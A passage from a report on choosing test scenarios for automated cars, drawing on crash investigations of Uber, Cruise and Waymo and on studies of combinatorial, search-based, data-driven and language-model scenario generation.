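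Automatic sorting still depends on human judgment. People chose the nine vehicles and the three seconds, and they limited the inputs to positions and speeds, so rain and low sun can't form a category. The network also assigns every scenario to its closest template, however far away that is, so it would put a car driving the wrong way in an existing category unless somebody set a distance beyond which a scenario counts as new.

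### Checking the estimates

*Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (2025), a review by researchers at four European organisations, found that completeness receives the least attention of the six kinds of scenario measure it covers. Researchers don't agree on the definition. The review mostly uses the word for how fully a single scenario is described. It also cites Glasmacher and colleagues, who call a set of categories complete if "all relevant driving situations are adequately captured", with no further explanation of "adequately".

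Some researchers look for saturation instead. They count the different sequences of manoeuvres in their recordings and expect the count to level off as they add data. But according to the review, nobody knows where the count will settle, so nobody can calculate how much is missing. Glasmacher and colleagues fit a curve to the growth in covered parameter values and extend it to predict the final level. This gives a percentage, but its accuracy depends on the assumed shape of the curve, and the curve reaches 100% only with infinite data.

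A low score can also be harmless, for example when the missing scenario cannot occur, such as rain inside a tunnel. The review calls on researchers to validate the measures on real data, combine them sensibly and help regulators interpret them. Companies need this too, judging by Song and colleagues' 2026 interviews.

A team could run a useful test with the existing highD recordings, which come from six sites. It could use five sites to estimate how often a new scenario type should appear, then count the new types at the sixth. If the estimate were far too low even for another motorway near Cologne, nobody should rely on the method for a whole country. An accurate estimate would support using the method for similar motorways, but not for mountain roads or for anything the cameras and categories leave out. To find what they leave out, the team would need scenarios that came from neither its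 experts nor its recordings, such as incidents involving automated cars already on the road.

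## Comparing scenario lists with road incidents

Incidents involving automated cars can reveal scenarios that neither experts nor recordings supplied. But a crash or recall reveals a gap in the developer's scenario list only if documents show that the scenario wasn't on it. The car may have failed for other reasons, which call for different repairs.

| Before the incident, the scenario was | Evidence needed | What to repair |
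|---|---|---|
| Not on the list | The list as it stood, without the scenario | The list |
| Tested and passed | A passing result for the software in use | The pass criterion or the number of repeats |
| Tested with unsuitable values | The parameter ranges and steps | The ranges or steps |
| Tested in a poor simulation | A comparison of simulated and real sensor data | The simulator |
| Tested only on older software | The dates of tests and releases | The rule for repeating tests |
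| Tested and failed | The failing result and the decision to go ahead | The way the company makes such decisions |

### A woman pushing a bicycle in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

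The car was travelling at 71 km/h when its sensors detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, switching back and forth several times. With each switch it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or move along the next lane. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By then the car was about 22 metres away and needed at least 27 metres to stop at the hardest braking the software allowed. In emergencies, the software also delayed braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and relied on the human operator, who had been looking down at her phone, to step in.

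According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". This describes the software, not the test suite, so it doesn't show that the suite lacked such a scenario. People at Uber knew about jaywalkers. The company used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for them, and operators told investigators that they had encountered jaywalkers on the road. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

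Although Uber's software had no concept of jaywalking, it could predict that a pedestrian would cross the road if it consistently recognised her as a pedestrian. It might have passed a jaywalking test with an ordinary dummy and still failed one with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The missing concept therefore doesn't show that Uber never ran a jaywalking test. The investigation doesn't establish whether Uber's list lacked jaywalkers, included them only without bicycles, or included a test that the car had failed.

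The scenario wasn't hard to stage. Thatcham Research in Britain later repeated it on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard car of the same model, with the manufacturer's emergency braking switched on, either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. Uber had disabled that system during automated driving, partly because its radar could interfere with Uber's.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to expect pedestrians to cross anywhere, to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake without the one-second delay. In a simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This is good evidence that the changes fixed this failure, but weaker evidence that the software would handle other unusual pedestrians, because the engineers already knew what the car would meet.

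### A pedestrian under the car in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her at 30 km/h, stopped for a fraction of a second, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres.

Cruise (2024) filed two investigation reports with a California regulator, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent attributed the dragging of the pedestrian mainly to the software misidentifying where the taxi had hit her. Just before impact, the lidar sensors used to determine this detected only her raised leg, and the software placed her at the side of the car. The taxi therefore pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane and didn't need to move, but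 an error in its map kept the software from recognizing this. Exponent found no hardware or software faults that could have contributed, so this was the kind of harm that ISO 21448 covers.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the taxi had earlier sped up by about 13 km/h while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because a learned model correctly predicted that she would be gone in time. A test that checked only for collisions would have passed this behaviour, but a test based on California's traffic rules, which require drivers to slow down for pedestrians in crosswalks, would have failed it.

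Koopman also reports that Cruise staff described tracking a pedestrian through this impact as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". The staff were discussing a crash that had already happened, so their remarks don't show what was on the scenario list before it. Neither investigation covered Cruise's wider safety processes. The company's recall notice, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), describes about three weeks of simulations and searches through old driving data, all done after the crash. The public documents therefore don't show whether the scenario was missing from the list.

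Recordings were unlikely to include this scenario. Cruise estimated that its cars, with the old software, could have had one comparable crash with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. By the 3/p rule, a fleet would have to drive 30 million to 300 million miles for a 95% chance of at least one such crash. An expert, however, could have written the scenario without imagining the whole chain of events. "A person is under the car after a collision" would have been enough, without any mention of the Nissan. The recall notice describes the problem almost as simply, as one that could follow a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground. Cruise says that its updated software would have kept the taxi stationary.

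### Stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and stay stopped while it shows them. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release dated 20 August. The software already had features that moved the car if it was blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and it began to classify the car as blocking the school bus.

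A test on the previous release might have found nothing wrong. A test on the new release could have missed the fault if it ended as soon as the car stopped. The guide word "short", which in the HAZOP example led to the scenario of a car releasing its brakes too soon, would have been a useful prompt. The recall report gives no details of how Waymo tested the August release.

Waymo installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, after what it calls successful validation. The company links the fault to 12 citations and no collisions. In an email to Waymo, NHTSA mentioned a letter listing 19 incidents, some of which may have had other causes or may not have led to a citation. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Waymo was testing with school buses by early December, when it took two cars to a parking lot offered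 by Austin's school district and tested them with seven buses from different manufacturers.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a later violation, on 12 January. A Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Only a test that included a remote assistant who could answer wrongly could have revealed this problem.

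In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the software fix was adequate (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, and NHTSA hasn't yet reached a conclusion. Tests that lacked the right variations, or left out the remote assistant, are a likelier explanation for the later incidents than a missing scenario.

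### Flood water and roadworks

Waymo issued two more recalls in 2026 that are relevant to the choice of scenarios. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and kept going. Somebody had evidently considered floods, since the car could detect one. The report limits the defect to "higher speed roadways", which suggests that the problem was the combination of flooding and speed.

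As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This takes many flood scenarios out of the design domain, so an engineer could reasonably remove them from the test suite. Keeping a few would be safer, because weather forecasts and maps will sometimes be wrong and a car may still encounter a flood.

The other recall concerned motorway roadworks. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted motorway driving again and began updating the software in June so that cars would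 recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow down inside them.

Roadworks have their own layer in the six-layer scheme for describing scenarios, so they would be hard to overlook completely. The two groups of events have similar descriptions but pose different problems for the software, which has to obey a sign at a ramp in one and interpret a row of cones while avoiding something else in the other. A team that responded to the Phoenix events by adding only closed ramps to its list could still have missed the second problem.

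The seven events on one day also show how a scenario that looks rare when averaged over a year can cause several incidents in a day. Unlike human drivers, automated cars can run the same software, so they can all make the same mistake at the same place.

None of these four recall reports includes what the company had tested before the incidents. The form has sections for the defect, the cause, the chronology and the remedy, but none for earlier tests. Waymo left the cause section blank in all three of its reports, and Cruise marked it "not reported". Manufacturers could quickly fill in a section on whether the scenario was on the test list, with which parameter values and with what result, and outsiders could then learn much more from each recall.

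### What is hard for people and what is hard for machines

Crash databases are a popular source of scenarios, and Waymo and other companies use them. Most of the crashes involve human drivers, so the databases mainly show where people fail. A driver who is tired, drunk or looking at a phone can crash in a situation that is easy for a computer. Computers can also fail at things people do without thinking.

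The San Francisco crash illustrates both. Exponent's report, in Cruise's filing, gives reasons why a human driver in the taxi's position might have hit the pedestrian too. Glare or the pillar beside the windscreen could have hidden her. People also take about 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and braking would have taken another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. The total is 3.1 to 4.2 seconds, but the taxi hit her only 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did.

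The taxi's sensors had detected the pedestrian 38 seconds before the impact, but its software began to lose track of her after the Nissan hit her. Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided her by braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. It sent the brake command about half a second too late. Exponent also concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and wouldn't have driven on without checking what had happened. A database of human crashes would therefore contain many collisions like the first part of this event, but probably few in which the driver then drove on without checking.

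Two other Cruise recalls support the same conclusion. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* describes software that could mispredict the movement of articulated vehicles. Cruise issued another recall in 2024 for unexpected braking. NHTSA had received three reports of rear-end collisions in which a Cruise car braked hard in response to someone approaching quickly from behind. Most human drivers wouldn't brake hard in that situation, so scenarios based on human crashes are unlikely to test for it.

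Crashes involving automated cars don't solve the problem by themselves. NTSB's report on Uber's automation counts 37 crashes and incidents involving the company's test cars in automated mode in the 18 months or so before the Tempe crash:

| What happened | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind | 25 | 68% |
| Another vehicle sideswiped the Uber car | 8 | 22% |
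| The Uber car hit an object or a parked car | 2 | 5% |
| A pedestrian damaged a stationary Uber car | 2 | 5% |

In one of the two cases where the Uber car hit something, the operator had taken control to avoid an oncoming vehicle. A team that chose its scenarios in proportion to these numbers would have mostly tested the car being hit from behind. It would have had no reason to test a pedestrian crossing the road, which was the situation in the next serious crash.

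The table also shows why total crash rates are little help in choosing scenarios. Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation*, cite 9.1 crashes per million miles for self-driving cars in 2020 and 4.1 for human drivers. If most of the self-driving crashes were like Uber's, the difference could come largely from how other drivers behave around automated cars, or from test fleets reporting minor bumps that ordinary drivers never report.

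The mix of crash types can also change as systems improve. In Engadget's *Waymo's robotaxi fleet is being recalled again*, Waymo's chief safety officer says that the company's cars have far fewer crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. If so, the system already handles many of the pedestrian scenarios in police records well. They are still worth keeping to check that an update hasn't broken anything, but they are less likely to reveal a new failure.

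### Why human crashes still matter

A pedestrian hit at 30 km/h suffers much the same injuries whether a person or a computer is driving, so records of crashes by human drivers are a good guide to severity. They also show what other road users do, such as crossing between junctions or stepping into the road after drinking, and people will keep doing these things around self-driving cars.

The Tempe crash supports this argument. In an earlier study of 15 pedestrian crashes, the NTSB found that six happened at night and three at twilight, and that alcohol or drugs impaired the pedestrian's decisions in six. The woman in Tempe was crossing at night with a high level of methamphetamine in her blood. Fifteen crashes are too few to estimate how common such circumstances are, but a tester who had read about them would have had good reason to test a scenario in which a pedestrian crosses in the dark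 and doesn't get out of the way.

Exposure is harder to estimate from crash records than severity, because it depends partly on how the automated car drives. An automated car that brakes unexpectedly will meet more drivers who are too close behind it than a human driver would. Crash records also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. The five other vehicles that passed the school bus in Austin wouldn't appear in a crash database, although the bus's cameras recorded such violations.

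Even the severity of a human driver's crash can mislead testers if the automated car does something afterwards that a person wouldn't. When testers take a pedestrian collision from police records, they should keep the simulation running after the impact to see whether the car stays where it is.

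## Combinatorial, data-driven, search-based and generated scenarios

Experts leave many scenarios off their lists, and crash records mostly show where human drivers fail. Software can add scenarios by combining conditions systematically, extracting events from recordings, searching a simulator for failures, or writing descriptions with a language model. These methods are good at finding combinations and exact values that people wouldn't think to try. They seldom find a condition that nobody has named, recorded or built into the simulator, so the scenarios still depend partly on people's choices.

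### Covering every pair of conditions

Suppose a team describes a pedestrian crossing the road with ten factors, such as weather, light, road surface and type of pedestrian, and gives each factor four values. That makes 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Combinatorial testing reduces this number by assuming that most failures need only a few conditions at once. If two conditions are enough, the team needs a suite in which every value of one factor appears at least once with every value of every other factor. It can build one as follows:

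1. Experts name the factors and choose a few values for each.
2. They rule out impossible combinations, such as snow in a tunnel.
3. Software builds a short list of tests that contains every remaining pair of values.
4. Engineers run the tests and look for conditions that the failures share.

Ten factors with four values each form 45 pairs of factors, and each pair of factors has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values. If every combination is possible, the suite has to cover 720 pairs of values. Each test covers 45 of them, so the suite needs at least 16 tests. Sixteen tests are enough for five factors, but ten factors need more.

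Ten factors don't need many more tests than five. If the values of each factor are numbered from 1 to 4, the 16 tests for five factors can be extended to ten by giving factors six to ten the same values as factors one to five. This misses only the pairs in which a factor and its copy have different values. Twelve more tests cover those pairs, each with one value for all of the first five factors and a different value for all of the last five. That makes 28 tests, so the smallest possible suite for ten factors has between 17 and 28.

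Those 28 tests include pairs that an expert might skip, such as a wheelchair user in fog. But they contain at most 44% of the possible combinations of three values. If the car fails only for a wheelchair user on ice in low sun, the suite will probably miss it.

Birkemeyer and Schaefer, in *Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, tried the method on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. They described motorway scenarios with 197 features, which allow about 152 trillion combinations. Suites that covered every feature had 7 scenarios, and suites that covered every pair of features had 80. To compare the suites, they made 62 versions of the cruise control, each with one planted error, and counted how many each suite exposed through a safety-critical incident.

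The suites that covered every pair of features exposed more faults than those that covered single features, but suites of 80 randomly picked scenarios typically exposed about as many as the pair suites. The number of faults exposed varied more among the random suites, so the main benefit of covering every pair was a more dependable result, which still matters to a team that will build only one suite.

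The experiment also tested the common expert practice of dividing continuous quantities into classes. Experts had split speed, rain and temperature into three classes each, assuming that the system behaves the same way throughout a class. Birkemeyer and Schaefer compared these classes with exact values drawn at random. The random values did better in suites of 7 scenarios and about as well in suites of 80. Results improved further when the values were redrawn until the cruise control had traffic to react to. The experts' classes brought no visible advantage even for this fairly simple function, though errors planted in it are only a rough guide to how a learned system fails.

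Choosing the features is harder to automate. In this study, the features were limited to what the simulation tool could represent, so the 152 trillion combinations were too. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) reviewed 86 papers for *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* and knew of no method for defining a design domain completely. A team that lists the types of pedestrian as adult, child, jogger and wheelchair user will never test someone pushing a bicycle, even if it covers every pair.

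### Extracting scenarios from recordings

Recordings of driving can contain causes of hazards that nobody listed. One manufacturer in the 2022 interviews by Song and colleagues used such recordings to test automatic emergency braking. Its engineers collected data from hundreds of thousands of kilometres of driving, defined a hazardous event, such as full braking for no reason, and searched the data for everything that had triggered it. The experts had to name only the event, not its causes. A HAZOP team could use the guide word "more" to name the same event but never think of the steel bridge joint that causes it.

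Practitioners also said that engineers have to label the data, define criteria and keep collecting more as the system changes. New sensors can make old recordings unusable, so one participant wanted more recordings from roadside sensors. People also often anticipate a danger and avoid it, so accident databases lack some events in which an automated car might have crashed.

An assessment published in October 2026 shows how expert choices and recorded data fit together. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, open-source software for driverless cars, in a simulation of the University of Michigan's Mcity test track. For the first part of the assessment they proceeded like this:

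1. They chose 14 driving skills, or "behavioral competencies", from libraries based on earlier studies, standards and industry practice.
2. They described a scenario for each skill with a few parameters. For the cut-in, these were the gap and the difference in speed.
3. They extracted 11,701 cut-ins from Argoverse 2, a public dataset of recorded traffic, to find out how often different values occur.
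4. They calculated how hard the automated car would have to brake to avoid a crash, and compared this with how hard human drivers brake in cut-ins.
5. They sorted the possible tests into five risk levels and drew tests from the middle three, with more from the high-risk region.

| Risk level | Share of human drivers who braked at least as hard as the test requires | Included in the tests |
|---|---|---|
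| Trivial | More than 80% | No |
| Low | 10% to 80% | Yes |
| Medium | 1% to 10% | Yes |
| High | Less than 1% | Yes |
| Infeasible | None | No |

This produced 36 cut-in tests. The researchers ran every test three times, and a single collision meant that the software failed the skill. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills. These are some of the results:

| Skill | Tests | Runs with a collision | Result |
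|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to a car cutting in | 36 | 0% | Pass |
| Respond to a pedestrian on a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass |
| Respond to a pedestrian crossing elsewhere | 33 | 79% | Fail |
| Respond to an oncoming vehicle entering the lane | 51 | 71% | Fail |
| Respond to a vehicle entering a roundabout | 74 | 46% | Fail |
| Turn left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 3% | Fail |

The two pedestrian skills would look like near-duplicates on many lists, and a team that kept only the crosswalk test would have concluded that the software handles pedestrians well. The recordings couldn't have prevented this mistake, because people had to decide to test the two skills separately.

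Other expert choices influenced the results. The 14 skills cover crash types that made up 63.3% of crashes reported in the surrounding county in 2021, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the skills may not represent all urban driving. In the cut-in tests, the other car changes lanes at a constant speed, although de Gelder and Op den Camp had found that including its acceleration brings results closer to those for recorded movements. The "infeasible" level depends on what human drivers have done, so it could exclude tests that a computer with faster reactions would pass.

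Under the pass rule, only a collision counts as a failure. Autoware passed the cut-in tests even though it overreacted in 81% of the runs, which could be dangerous with a van close behind. The researchers also gave the software the true positions of other road users instead of simulated sensor data, so none of the tests could reveal a failure to detect someone, however realistic the recorded cut-ins were.

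### Searching a simulator for failures

Search-based testing uses the result of one test to choose the next. The software works in a loop:

1. It simulates a few concrete scenarios.
2. It gives each a score, such as the smallest distance between the two cars.
3. It keeps the scenarios with the closest calls and changes their values slightly.
4. It repeats this until it finds a crash or runs out of time.

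The system in an earlier example crashes whenever a car cuts in 14 to 19 metres ahead but passes tests at 20 and 30 metres. Suppose the cars come within 1 metre of each other in the 20-metre test and within 8 metres in the 30-metre test. A search would try values near 20 metres, such as 18, and find the crash that the fixed steps skipped.

Search-based testing works only if the score changes as scenarios get closer to a failure. If a recognition system reliably detects ordinary pedestrians but not a person pushing a bicycle, tests with ordinary pedestrians may produce no close calls for the search to follow. A search can also settle on one kind of failure and keep producing versions of it. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* contrasts search with combinatorial testing, which explores more widely but doesn't target dangerous scenarios.

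Few of the practitioners Song and colleagues interviewed used search, though those who discussed it were interested. Their main complaint was about relevance. Two engineers at one company said that search could produce unrealistic or extremely unlikely scenarios. An engineer at another company found that very few of the scenarios concerned his team's perception system. Two others expected search to find plenty of unsafe scenarios but said these wouldn't be very useful until somebody worked out what they meant.

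A search can produce impossible tests. In the cut-in with a closing speed of 25 km/h, a car that brakes instantly at 6 m/s² needs about 4 metres to match the other car's speed. If the software can choose any gap, it will soon find that a gap of 3 metres causes a crash, but that crash is not evidence about the quality of the driving system. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* concludes that most methods for generating critical tests ignore what the vehicle can physically do and therefore fail systems unfairly.

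Experts can prevent this by limiting the ranges or by first checking whether any response could avoid the crash. But they shouldn't keep only the hardest tests that remain. The same work tested eight open-source driving systems, and for most of them passing a harder test didn't guarantee passing an easier one. When testing how far its sensors could detect objects, one manufacturer in the interviews tested the worst case and assumed that anything less severe would be safe.

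Not everyone at these companies worried about unrealistic scenarios. One product owner thought the industry still had too few critical scenarios to worry about having too many. Another participant pointed out that electric scooters were once new and that aeroplanes have landed on roads. These examples are a good reason to keep a scenario that is merely unlikely, but they don't justify failing a car for a crash that no car could avoid.

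### Making dangerous traffic more common

Several practitioners suggested building probability into the search. Liu and colleagues do something similar in the second part of their assessment, which they explain in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026). They simulate ordinary traffic using models of human drivers, then make dangerous manoeuvres by other vehicles more frequent. Each crash counts for less if the manoeuvre that led to it was more common in the test than on the road:

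estimated crash rate = average of (crash × p / q)

Here "crash" is 1 if there is a crash and 0 if not, p is the probability of the events in ordinary traffic, and q is their probability in the test. Suppose a driver runs a red light once in 100,000 junction crossings on the road and once in 100 in the simulation. A resulting crash in the simulation would count as one thousandth of a crash. The test includes many more dangerous situations than ordinary driving, but the estimated crash rate is still the rate for ordinary driving.

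After about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity, the researchers estimated that Autoware would crash about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the models of other drivers. In the simulation, those drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the recorded rate of 3.00 in Michigan, and the mix of crash types was also similar. These similarities don't show that the simulated drivers would react realistically to a car that drives as strangely as Autoware sometimes did.

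Liu and colleagues give three examples of problems that this part of the assessment uncovered:

- **A car stuck in a roundabout.** When another car edged into a small roundabout, Autoware replanned its path and then stopped for good. This happened only when the two cars were in particular positions. The developers fixed the fault after hearing about it.
- **Crashes with aggressive drivers.** Autoware had the right of way in a roundabout and didn't slow down for drivers who were clearly not going to yield.
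- **Stopping at a green light.** Autoware waited for a car that was facing a red light, because its predictions didn't take traffic lights into account.

The stuck car is the best argument for this method, because an expert is very unlikely to have specified those positions, and the software would have passed a test that counted only collisions. The other two problems are less surprising. Autoware failed at responding to a vehicle entering a roundabout, which was already one of the 14 skills, and Autoware's manual already described the problem with traffic lights.

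### Snow, gravel and motorcycles

*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, the 2023 review of about 150 papers, looked for things that generated scenarios left out. The papers all appeared before 2023, so the review is now mainly of historical interest. None of the data-driven, search-based or combinatorial methods covered everything that a real design domain would probably need. The missing elements were ordinary and included gravel, yellow lane markings, a broken bulb in a traffic light, motorcycles and snow.

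Search-based methods, and to some extent data-driven ones, focused on the movements of road users. Combinatorial and expert-based methods covered the road, its equipment, temporary changes, traffic and weather more evenly. The reviewers suspected that limited simulators partly caused the gaps. For example, a simulator that can't simulate snow can't produce snowy scenarios, even with a well-designed search or a test set that covers every pair of conditions.

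The reviewers used their own expert knowledge to identify what the automated methods had missed, and they note that expert-based methods could in principle include all of it. This way of checking favours experts, because people who know about driving can easily notice that snow is missing but can't list what others with the same knowledge overlook. The review is therefore good evidence that the automated methods had gaps, but it doesn't show that an expert's list would have had fewer.

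### Language models as authors of scenarios

Language models might fill such gaps, because they learn from text that mentions snow, gravel and motorcycles many times. *AgentDrive* (2026) contains 300,000 driving scenarios written by a language model. They vary along seven axes that its creators defined in advance, including driver behaviour, road layout and traffic density. Generating more scenarios along those axes wouldn't make up for an axis the creators had left out, just as covering every pair doesn't make up for a missing factor.

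Other researchers use the models to turn existing records into scenarios rather than to invent new ones. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) describes software that converts crash reports and sketches into simulations, which the researchers run with Autoware. They sampled 100 of the 2,538 cases in a US crash database. People still prepared the reference descriptions used to check the model's accuracy and chose the Californian traffic rules used to judge the driving. The software may save a lot of work, but its scenarios share the crash reports' bias towards human mistakes.

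*A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving*, from December 2025, analysed 31 studies and 10 earlier surveys. It found no standard measures of quality and too little coverage of scenarios for specific design domains. It also notes that a model's description of a scenario can read well but require a vehicle to move in a physically impossible way. A simulator can detect such errors automatically, but it is much harder to detect that a possible scenario is irrelevant or that an important one is missing.

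Studies rarely compare scenario-generation methods with human experts. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) covers 91 studies, of which 62 mainly compared a new method with existing ones. It lists only two that used human experts as a baseline. More often, people judged whether the generated scenarios were realistic or matched their descriptions. This can catch bad scenarios but doesn't show whether an expert would have written a better set.

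### Nine models and 3,000 hazard analyses

The most detailed comparison with experts concerns hazards rather than complete test suites. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, collected 3,000 cases from hazard analyses that certified safety engineers carried out for real car projects. All involve the same malfunction, in which the car produces unrequested driving force. The researchers gave nine language models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a description of the road, weather, speeds and positions. The models had to describe the hazardous event, identify who was at risk, and rate the risk under ISO 26262.

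Another language model compared the written answers with the engineers' and scored them from 0 to 1. On a sample of 180 answers, its scores agreed closely with those of certified engineers. The models almost always identified the right people at risk, scoring close to 1. No model scored above 0.20 for the event itself, where the score depended on whether the answer preserved the chain of causes and the details of the situation.

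Wu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the models are generally good at writing hazardous events. These scores better support calling the events plausible. In one example, the engineers had written that the car accelerates on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model wrote that the car accelerates on a straight road and hits the vehicle ahead. The missing distance matters because it affects whether the driver has time to react. However, the situation as printed doesn't mention a slope, so it may be unfair to fault the model for omitting it.

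The risk ratings were also poor. The researchers calculated an F1 score for each risk level, which combines the share of the model's answers at that level that were right with the share of true cases it found. They averaged these scores, giving rare and common levels equal weight. The best model scored 0.261 out of a possible 1. A few simple rules about speed, weather and road type scored 0.171, higher than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

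When the researchers asked the models to write out their reasoning first, the share of level A to C hazards that the models underrated as QM, the category with no special safety requirements, rose from 15% to 41%. In another case, a model overrated the risk to a pedestrian crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing down from 40 km/h. The engineers thought the driver could easily avoid a collision and chose level B, but the model rated the situation as hard to control and chose D. Either error would distort a ranking of scenarios.

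The engineers' ratings are matters of judgment. In the pod workshop, experienced specialists rated the same hazard anywhere from A to C. The two reviewers who checked each case in SAFARI agreed about 90% of the time, but they were reviewing existing ratings, which makes agreement easier. Some of the models' errors could therefore be reasonable disagreements with the engineers, but that is unlikely to explain scores this low. Newer models may do better.

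### What models add to an expert's list

SAFARI scores models on their agreement with the engineers, so it can't measure novelty. A model would lose marks for describing a real hazard the engineers had missed. The best available numbers on novelty come from a different field. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models and people looked for errors in how cancer research papers presented their results. A human evaluator found four errors. GPT-5 found one of those four and three others that the evaluator had missed.

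The person and the model together found seven errors, nearly twice as many as either found alone. A second model would probably add less than a second person would. When listing a paper's limitations, the models tended to emphasise the same ones, while the experts named different, complementary ones. These numbers are small and come from a task quite unlike listing traffic scenarios, but they fit the earlier advice to choose panel members with different blind spots.

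In hazard analysis, models from different companies also produce overlapping lists. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) reports STPA results from four vendors' models for systems that include automatic emergency braking. The models listed between 7 and 13 losses for each system, and all included the same core ones, such as death or injury in a collision and damage to vehicles. Losses are the easiest part of an STPA to agree on, so this overlap gives little reason to expect that the models would also find the scenario in which a cyclist briefly hides a pedestrian.

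A model's list could also reduce what the experts contribute. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), a theoretical paper on safety engineering, examines whether engineers who start from an AI-written analysis will adopt its framing and overlook what it leaves out. It cites Diemert and Weber, who found useful information in 64% of a language model's hazard-analysis responses. It also cites an experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

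Neither result measures how many hazards an engineer overlooks after reading a model's list. But the concern is credible, because people in the fault-tree experiments hardly noticed the missing branches. As with a scenario catalogue, engineers should write their own list before reading the model's. The team can then also count the hazards each list adds, which it can't do if the engineers have only edited the model's text.

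### Experts and software on the same system

Published studies in which experts and software each build a complete suite for the same system are hard to find. Birkemeyer and Schaefer compared only one expert choice, the classes of parameter values, with random selection. The simulations of the Waterloo shuttle bus found a case that the hazard analysis had missed, but the simulations had been set up with the help of that analysis, so the two methods weren't independent.

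The Mcity assessment comes closest to a comparison, since Liu and colleagues tested Autoware both on skills that people had chosen and in simulated adversarial traffic. The skills took 783 tests, or 2,349 short runs, while the traffic simulation took about 3,500 laps and 936 hours of computing. Because the effort was unequal and the study doesn't count the failures that only one method revealed, its results don't show which was better. The skill tests showed which manoeuvres Autoware handles badly, while the traffic simulation showed how often it would crash and exposed a fault that depended on exact positions.

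### What hybrid designs leave to people

Most of the practitioners Song and colleagues interviewed wanted to combine methods. One senior engineer said that experts quickly produce a good first set of scenarios but soon stop adding coverage. Two engineers at the same company argued that every method needs experts, who must define what counts as critical and decide whether a scenario is relevant. They also adjust the mix as a system matures. An early prototype may fail simple, common scenarios, so they leave most of the critical ones until later.

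Two designs from 2026 divide the work more formally. In *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026), a person describes what should happen without specifying exactly how. For an overtaking manoeuvre, the person might specify that one car starts 10 to 20 metres behind another, moves into the lane to its left, and ends up 5 to 10 metres ahead of it in the original lane. Software finds a sequence of actions that fits the description, and a motion planner turns those actions into paths that real cars could follow. A monitor then rejects any simulation that doesn't match the description.

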